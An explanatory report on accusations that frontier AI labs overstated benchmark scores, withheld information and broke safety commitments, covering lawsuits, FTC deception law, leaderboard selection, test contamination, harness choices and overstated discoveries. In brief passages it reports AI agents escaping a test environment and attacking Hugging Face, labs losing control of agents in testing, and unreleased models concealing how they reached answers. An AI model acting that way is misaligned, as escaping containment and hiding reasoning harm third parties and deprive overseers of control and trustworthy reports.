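# Have frontier AI labs cut corners and misled the public about their products?

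## What are the labs accused of, and what would prove it?

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Five American companies draw most of the public criticism: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (which builds its models into Facebook and WhatsApp), and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Critics and former employees accuse these companies of overstating what their models can do, testing them too little before release, and telling the public only part of what they know.

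In 2026 the accusations reached the courts. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June (*Complaint*, 2026). Eight more states sued in October, according to *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (Mint, 2026), and California followed in November. *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (CBS News) reports that a coalition of nonprofit groups has also sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit together. OpenAI responded to a similar suit from Texas by saying that it works with experts to keep improving ChatGPT's safeguards, and that rules should bind the whole industry and "not just one company" (*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, FOX 7 Austin).

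Much of the argument is about a few documents that labs publish. Before releasing a model to customers, a lab trains it, tests it in house and sometimes gives access to a third-party evaluator, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute. The launch announcement usually includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. A longer document, the system card (some developers call it a model card), reports on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests.

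A lab's safety framework is a standing policy that covers more than one launch. It states which dangers the lab tests for and what the lab will do if a model reaches a set level. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists one for each of the five labs, under names such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. METR compared three such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards fall short, but expressed only an intention to explore outside oversight.

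### What the labs promised in 2023 and 2024

Labs have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires them to make. In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted a set of commitments that the Biden administration had brokered. xAI, then newly founded, was not among them, so nobody can fairly accuse it of breaking those commitments.

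The text, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models through internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), covering biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft.
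4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publicly report each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society.
8. Build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The sixth commitment matters most for the charge of withholding information. It calls for reports on "significant" public releases of models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and anything else on the market in mid-2023, so a lab doesn't have to report on a model it uses only internally. A report should include the company's safety evaluations, significant limitations in performance, effects on fairness and bias, and adversarial testing results. A company needs to include dangerous-capability results only as far as it can responsibly disclose them. The text sets no deadline for the report. The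 companies meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

All five labs were among the sixteen signatories to the next set of commitments, which the UK government announced on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text. Signatories agree to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and say how they will keep risks below them. If they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

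That goes further than the White House text, and it covers models still inside the lab. But signatories may change their approach if they publish the change and their reasons, so a lab that weakens its framework and openly explains why has arguably kept its word on this point. Signatories may also withhold details if releasing them would raise risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

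Enforcement was weak from the start. Some of the White House commitments called for outside oversight, but they did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (Fortune, 2023). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve of the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit and found their commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them.

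### Four charges that people run together

"The labs misled us" can mean that a lab said something false, said something true but left out a fact that changes its meaning, or promised to do something and didn't do it. It can also mean that a lab was careless, which need not involve saying anything.

Suppose a lab launches a coding model and announces a benchmark score of 90 percent. The score is real, but the lab got it by letting the model try each task ten times and counting the best attempt. On a single attempt, which is how most customers will use it, the model scores 60 percent. The announcement mentions neither the ten attempts nor the lower score. The lab gave an outside evaluator the four weeks with the model that it had promised, and its own safety testing was thorough. The lab has still misled its customers by omission, even though it told no falsehood, kept its promise and took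 proper care.

Small changes to this example would change what the lab did wrong. If the announcement had claimed 90 percent on a single attempt, it would have been false. If the lab had published both scores and given the evaluator one week, it would have broken a promise, but it might not have been careless if a week was enough to find the serious problems. If it had published both scores, promised nothing and skipped its safety tests, it would have been honest but reckless.

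The charges need different proof.

| Charge | What the accuser must show | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The claim, and a record or measurement that contradicts it | Two honest tests can disagree if their harnesses differ |
| Misleading omission | The missing fact, and how the claim misleads without it | The lab is often the only one that holds the missing fact |
| Broken promise | The wording of the promise, and conduct that departs from it | Vague wording, and clauses that allow changes |
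| Too little care | What a careful developer would have done, and what this one did | Nobody has settled how much testing is enough |

On the last row, the White House text called the testing of models "an open area of scientific inquiry". That gives a lab some defence against a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't excuse falling short of its own procedures or ignoring a warning from its own staff.

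The same facts can support more than one charge. The Florida complaint alleges that OpenAI was negligent because it failed to test ChatGPT adequately. A separate deception count alleges that OpenAI falsely represented the testing as adequate. A court could accept the negligence count and reject the deception count if, for example, it found the testing poor but found no clear public claim about it. To prove negligence, the state must also show that the lack of care caused harm.

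### The legal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The statute it enforces bans deceptive acts, and for decades no single document set out the agency's view of what that meant. In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from past cases:

1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer.
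2. The agency judges this from the standpoint of a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about the product.

The agency has to show that people were likely to be misled, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or that anyone was actually fooled.

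The second element depends on the audience. The FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how that group would reasonably read it, so it would judge a benchmark table for software engineers differently from an advertisement telling parents that a chatbot is safe for teenagers. A claim can be deceptive even if most people understand it correctly, as long as a significant minority of reasonable consumers do not. The FTC also looks at the overall impression, and warns that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline. By that logic, a caveat deep in a system card might not correct a misleading announcement if few customers read beyond the announcement.

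Materiality is often easy to prove, because the FTC presumes that express claims are material and also treats claims or omissions that significantly involve health or safety as material.

The FTC says that not every omission is deceptive, even where the information would have benefited consumers. The omission has to make something misleading, whether a statement, a practice or an expectation that the seller created. Selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts while omitting or delaying unfavourable ones, is therefore a wider category than deception. Much of it may be legal but still deserve criticism. Broken promises fit the test less well. The FTC statement's examples are guarantees to buyers, such as a promise of "immediate and prompt" delivery. If a lab broke a pledge to a government, an accuser would have to argue that consumers heard the pledge as a claim about the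 product and that it affected their choices.

State law often follows the same pattern. The Florida complaint's definition of deception, taken from a 2003 decision of the state's supreme court, is almost word for word the FTC's. To win penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must also show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

An honest mistake can be deceptive under the FTC's test if it misleads reasonable buyers about something they care about. The agency also treats an objective claim as deceptive when the seller had no reasonable basis for it, because making such a claim implies having one. Most people forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie, and prompt correction counts for a lot in judging a lab's character, but it does not always undo the legal violation.

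Puffery is praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not pursue it. But the agency once refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerated claims led buyers to take the phrase seriously. The Florida complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". That claim is borderline, because nobody can measure it exactly but a user could reasonably take it as a promise of expert accuracy. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's claim that its ChatGPT agent beats human performance on realistic data science tasks "by a significant margin". This claim is testable, so it is much harder to defend as puffery.

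### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The evidence against the labs ranges from official findings to rumour. In rough order of strength:

1. A court finding. The court has heard both sides and applied rules of evidence. A settlement is weaker, because companies often settle without admitting anything.
2. A company admission. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has called this a "warning shot" and acknowledged that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That is strong evidence of what happened. It is not an admission of carelessness.
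3. A contemporaneous document, such as an email, a test log or a diary. Its author did not know what a later dispute would turn on. The Florida complaint quotes private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered whether to "just flip to a for-profit". The risk is selection, since an opponent chooses which lines to quote.
4. Sworn testimony. Witnesses face penalties for lying, and the other side can question them. They may still misremember, or have a stake in the result.
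5. A named account. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", in an essay that the newsletter thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Readers can check who he is and what he was in a position to see, though "careful enough" remains a judgement.
6. An anonymous report. The news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources when it reported that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers, according to IBTimes UK in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The number helps. Readers still cannot weigh the sources' motives.
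7. An untested allegation. A lawsuit states one side's case before anyone has examined it. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief".

This order is only a guide, since a detailed anonymous report can be stronger evidence than a vague one from a named source. Tracing a claim to its original source also helps. The Florida complaint accuses Altman of a "pattern of deception", but that passage relies on a *New Yorker* article and quotes an unnamed board member, so repeating the claim in a lawsuit doesn't make the evidence for it any stronger.

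Admissions reported by an opponent need the same care. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Until readers can see OpenAI's own words, they have only California's description of an admission. OpenAI replies that it published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that every major lab has identified the same problem.

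### Why competition rewards speed and favourable claims

Critics often point to the labs' motives, which don't prove any of the four charges but do make them more plausible. A lab that holds a model back for another month of testing bears the cost alone while its rivals keep selling, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The sums are large. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company might slow down "even when it costs us", which assumes that slowing down would hurt the company. CBS News reports that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, as one would expect if they think slowing down alone is expensive.

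Competition can also keep sellers honest. The FTC notes in its statement that sellers have little reason to mislead customers about cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because disappointed customers do not come back. Chatbots partly fit that description. A programmer finds out within days whether a model writes usable code, and can switch to a rival. But the programmer has no practical way to check whether the lab tested whether the model would help with biological weapons, or how often the lab's agents got out of their test environment. A flattering claim about either loses the lab few customers, at least until something goes wrong in public.

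## Can a lab's benchmark scores be trusted?

Benchmark scores should be the easiest of a lab's claims to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. Some scores hold up well. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, describes reproducing the scores OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 on a coding benchmark, using OpenAI's own coding agent to run the model. Even in the disputed cases, nobody has shown that a lab made up a score. More often, the lab chose among several true scores or compared its own score with a rival's from a different set-up, and most readers had no way of noticing.

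### Publishing the best of many private attempts

Any score based on a sample depends partly on luck. On Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that most influenced which lab appeared to be ahead in 2024 and 2025, visitors see two anonymous responses to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes are converted into a rating for each model using a statistical method called Bradley-Terry, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. A model with a few thousand votes can easily be rated noticeably higher or lower than it should be.

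A lab can exploit this luck without cheating on any single test. Suppose it submits N variants of a model under private names, all equally good. Each gets a rating equal to the true value plus a random error, and the typical size of that error is the standard error, s. The lab publishes only the highest rating. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the published rating exceeds the true one on average by s × e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

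e(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The result is about 1.5 for N = 10 and about 2 for N = 27. A single variant has a 16% chance of scoring more than s above its true rating. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 99%.

To turn this into leaderboard points, we need a value for s. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the leaderboard's operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with error bars of about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, s is about 11 points. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard and now calls itself Arena, estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a lower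 s of about 5.

| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best one | In points, if s = 11 | In points, if s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 | 11 |

So a lab that tests 27 equally good variants can expect to gain 10 to 22 points from luck alone. On the leaderboard's scale, a 22-point lead means that users prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time, a difference hardly anyone would notice in use. But the ratings are so close together that a few points can change a model's rank. Four other models ranked between the two identical copies.

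Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google over three months, and none from academic labs. Adding the separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. To find these variants, they collected 5,800 head-to-head battles from the site in early 2025, including the models' responses about their own identity. They also analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

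Singh and colleagues also simulated the benefit of private testing, and these results are the weakest part of the paper. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. By the formula above, the first gain would require a spread between variants of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both come from the same simulation. Arena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily, and it is right that neither figure measures anything on the real leaderboard.

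Arena's other objections are less convincing. It points out that the error bars of the two identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap between them may be noise. That is true, but a lab that tests many variants and picks the best one benefits from noise. Arena also argues that fresh votes remove the effect of luck, which they do, but slowly. If a variant arrives with 3,000 votes from testing and then collects 3,000 new ones, about half of its lucky excess remains. Headlines about who tops the leaderboard appear at launch, before the new votes come in. Arena has since promised that when a developer tests more than 10 variants in parallel, it will mark the model's rating as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

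The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replies that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows, and that it helped Cohere, a smaller AI company, test nine unreleased models in early 2025. Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say that Cohere's private text variants were experiments for the study. Arena also promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording left some developers unsure.

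Variants sometimes differ in quality. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different candidates for a larger model, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much users liked them. In that case, choosing the better candidate is ordinary product development. The leaderboard's operators made much the same point in a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing helps labs match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". This defence holds only if the lab releases the variant that earned the rating.

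### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that was different from the public one and "optimized for conversationality", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. It went straight to second place, and people who tried the public version were puzzled because it seemed worse than models that ranked below it.

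LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. It released more than 2,000 of the battles, added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard, and said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The entry's name included the word "Experimental", but that was at most a hint that the model had been customized.

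Meta denied that it had artificially boosted its scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini (2026) in the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. LeCun was in a position to know, and he was speaking against his former employer's record. But "fudged" is a vague word and doesn't establish who decided what. LMArena's statement makes clear that the rating was real but belonged to a model customers could not get. That fits a charge of misleading omission better than one of false statement.

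### Training on the test

A model trained on a test's questions and answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Labs can include this material in the training data by accident, because they train on huge amounts of text from the internet and many benchmarks are public.

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of coding ability. OpenAI assembled it in 2024 from 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests then check. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the test, and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

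One was that the answers had leaked. OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question three others (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per problem to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced the official fix, or exact wording from the problem description, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's release notes. Those 31 tasks account for about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the preceding six months.

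The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI took 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six software engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. One task's tests rejected any fix that lacked a function with a particular name, although the task description never mentioned that name. A model that solved every problem except the flawed ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A score of 90% would have been evidence of a leak as much as of skill.

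OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had introduced as "contamination-resistant" in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of those to be broken (27% of the whole set), and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34%).

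The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some of the broken ones. Part of this has an innocent explanation, because some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

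These audits count in OpenAI's favour. The company found fault with a test it had built and another it had endorsed, and it included its own model among those with leaked answers. But it gave up SWE-bench Verified only when scores had almost stopped rising, so it lost little. Neither audit shows that any lab trained on the answers on purpose.

A subtler version is to train on questions like those in the test. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all Chatbot Arena data. When they trained a small model on data that was 70% from the Arena, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows that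 a model can learn a test's style without becoming much better at anything else.

### Choosing a favourable harness

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "saturates" the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and scores how efficiently it learns to win. On the day of the launch ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's preferred settings and 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness.

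The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. Under the standard harness, Astra had to rely on notes it wrote to itself. The alternative, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort (96.7%) than with the standard harness and maximum effort (62.7%).

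OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It had found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record of play once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that its products have both features, so a test without them understates what customers get. ARC Prize argues that using one plain harness for everybody is the only way to compare companies, and that a truly general intelligence should manage without special support. Both arguments are reasonable, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

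The table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is hard to defend. It sets Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness. The table therefore shows a gain of 92 points, but the like-for-like gain is 55. The comparison with Claude has the same weakness. The Next Web reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level.

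OpenAI does disclose its harness in a footnote, where it describes the changes as two settings that "better match real-world performance". But it doesn't give the 62.7% there, or say that Sol's score came from a different set-up. OpenAI had already published the finding that these settings tripled Sol's score on the public games, so it knew the comparison was uneven. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% without the caveat. If technology journalists missed the footnote, many customers will have too, and the FTC's warning about accurate text that fails to correct a false headline seems relevant.

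The Next Web, however, concludes that OpenAI "is not hiding anything", because any developer can use the same features. ARC Prize also ran both tests itself, and its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. (He was referring to the number of moves Astra needed, which the foundation measured with the more generous harness.) But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI" (artificial general intelligence), while OpenAI's Greg Brockman greeted the launch with "welcome to the AGI era", as The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports.

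### More attempts, more time and later edits

Reporting a score from several attempts isn't misleading if the lab also reports the single-attempt score, as OpenAI did for SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

Other rows in the same table are harder to interpret. On ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, OpenAI removed the usual six-hour limit for its own two models, Astra and Sol, and doesn't say whether Anthropic's models also ran without it. OpenAI says its models work so fast that the limit makes little difference. Astra scored 42.4%, 12 points above Claude Fable 5.1's 30.4%, so it would probably rank first either way. But Sol scored 30.3%, almost the same as Fable, so even a small advantage could change which of them ranks higher.

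OpenAI also notes under the tables that every score is "the maximum at any effort", meaning a model's best result across its reasoning settings. This is a mild form of the selection described above, and it may explain why Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 98.6% in a draft that journalists received before the launch to 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize measured exactly 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at "high", one or two steps lower. Most likely, OpenAI first reported the result at the top setting and then switched to the best of the six settings.

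More changes came after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of the announcement and found that five measures had changed within about three hours. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up in OpenAI's internal test, went from 4.2% to 2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics benchmark, fell from 87.8% to 78%. These two edits helped Astra's comparison the most, while others made it look worse, such as higher scores for two Anthropic models on a health benchmark. OpenAI's table now shows the original hallucination rate and FrontierMath score again.

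OpenAI told Forlini that most tests have noise of a few percentage points and that it made the fixes to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy saw a possible case of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise the score. They also complained that the system card doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody can check OpenAI's explanation. If the test had 100 questions, a rate of 4.2% would have a standard error of about 2 points, and a drop to 2% could easily be chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, and the drop would be unlikely to be chance.

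Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on benchmarks at the AI company Snorkel, was not surprised by last-minute changes, since labs are often still adjusting the model and its settings days before a launch. He would like companies to explain what they changed whenever they revise a score. OpenAI already does this once in its table, noting that Sol scored 5.5% on a new hacking test under a limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

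A chart can also mislead when its numbers are right. PC Gamer reported that at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart in which the bars for 69.1% and 30.8% were the same height. This made GPT-5, at 74.9%, look far ahead of the model that scored 69.1%. The same year, critics accused xAI of publishing misleading benchmark charts for its Grok 3 model, though this remains an allegation.

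### Paying for the test and seeing the answers

Benchmark creators can keep their questions secret to prevent leaks, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines this problem for evaluators that hide all or part of their method. FrontierMath shows how that trust can fail. Epoch AI, a research institute, created this set of original and very difficult mathematics problems in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved more than 25% of them, while rival models solved about 2%.

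According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI paid for the benchmark's 300 commissioned problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI could not reveal OpenAI's involvement without its permission. It asked for permission before it unveiled the benchmark in November, but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Even then, neither company explained that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

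That came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained in a post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many of the people working on the dataset had not known who was paying. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch AI concedes that the contract never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

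OpenAI's access to the answers doesn't prove that it used them in training, and OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development. The 50 held-back problems would have allowed an independent check, but Epoch AI was still finishing them. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, acknowledged that Epoch AI had not yet verified the 25% claim. The economist Paul Romer quotes Glazer's comment and, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, treats the affair as the collapse of the benchmark.

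Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, gives several reasons why both numbers could be right. OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch AI had used a newer set of problems, with 290 instead of 180. The released o3 was also a different model from the one OpenAI had demonstrated. ARC Prize, which had tested the early version, said that every version on sale was smaller, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the preview in ARC Prize's own tests.

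OpenAI's December figures also included a lower bound that matched Epoch AI's later result. So the 25% was probably a true score for a system that nobody could buy, and a careful reader could have found a more realistic number beside it.

### Who disclosed the problems, and were they deliberate?

Outsiders uncovered some of these cases, while the labs themselves revealed others.

| Case | How it came to light | Evidence of intent |
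|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena | Users noticed and LMArena confirmed it | Meta entered a customised model, and LeCun says the results were "fudged"; Meta denies boosting its scores |
| FrontierMath funding | OpenAI and Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024; a contractor's complaint brought out the rest | The contract let OpenAI decide when to reveal its role; there is no proof that it trained on the answers |
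| o3's 25% | Epoch AI and ARC Prize tested the released model | Weak, since OpenAI also published a lower figure |
| SWE-bench flaws | OpenAI published its own audits | None |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize published both scores, and OpenAI disclosed its harness in a footnote | OpenAI knew that the settings made a large difference |
| Edits to Astra's scores | Forlini compared archived copies | Unclear, because the edits went both ways and OpenAI reversed some of them |

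The Llama 4 and FrontierMath cases come closest to showing intent. Meta deliberately customised a model for a leaderboard, although it may have believed that the rules allowed this. OpenAI chose to keep its funding of FrontierMath confidential, and the funding became public only when OpenAI had a record score to announce. Companies often have commercial reasons for confidentiality, so proving that OpenAI planned to mislead people would require internal messages about why it wanted secrecy.

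## Have labs oversold their products and discoveries?

Since late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly announced that their models had made discoveries. So far the results have mostly held up better than the labs' descriptions of them. For such an announcement to be accurate, the result has to be correct and new, and the model has to have done the work the lab credits to it. Outsiders can rerun a benchmark fairly quickly, but checking a discovery can take specialists months, and the headlines appear on the first day.

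### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. The model had found ten existing papers and no new proofs, as *AI and Math State of the Art* recounts. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

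Bloom lists a problem as open on his site when he doesn't know of a published solution. GPT-5 had done something useful by searching a scattered literature and finding papers he had missed. Weil may have misunderstood the label, but "unsolved" was false, and asking Bloom before posting would have cleared this up.

Bloom corrected the claim within days and Weil deleted his post, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*. That speed suggests an enthusiastic mistake more than a plan to mislead. Still, people who had already read the post wouldn't learn from its deletion that it was wrong.

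### Claude's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the discovery to Claude "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for a closer look.

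One agent noticed a string of short, repeating pieces of DNA in some viruses that infect bacteria. The string was next to the gene for such an enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council the same day that the finding was "preliminary" but "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". Nobody yet knew what the system did, and other scientists had not reviewed the results.

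Anthropic's claim of novelty was narrower than the headline. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this too, saying that his group had studied the system for four years and had found those features more than a year earlier.

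Mestre's group had not published its work, but there is good evidence that the work existed. For an article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document the work. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and others had talked with Mestre about them "for years".

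It is much less clear whether Claude benefited from that work. Mestre had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, along with unpublished details, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. He was struck that Claude's agents had turned to the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biologists can't see those transcripts. It also said it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

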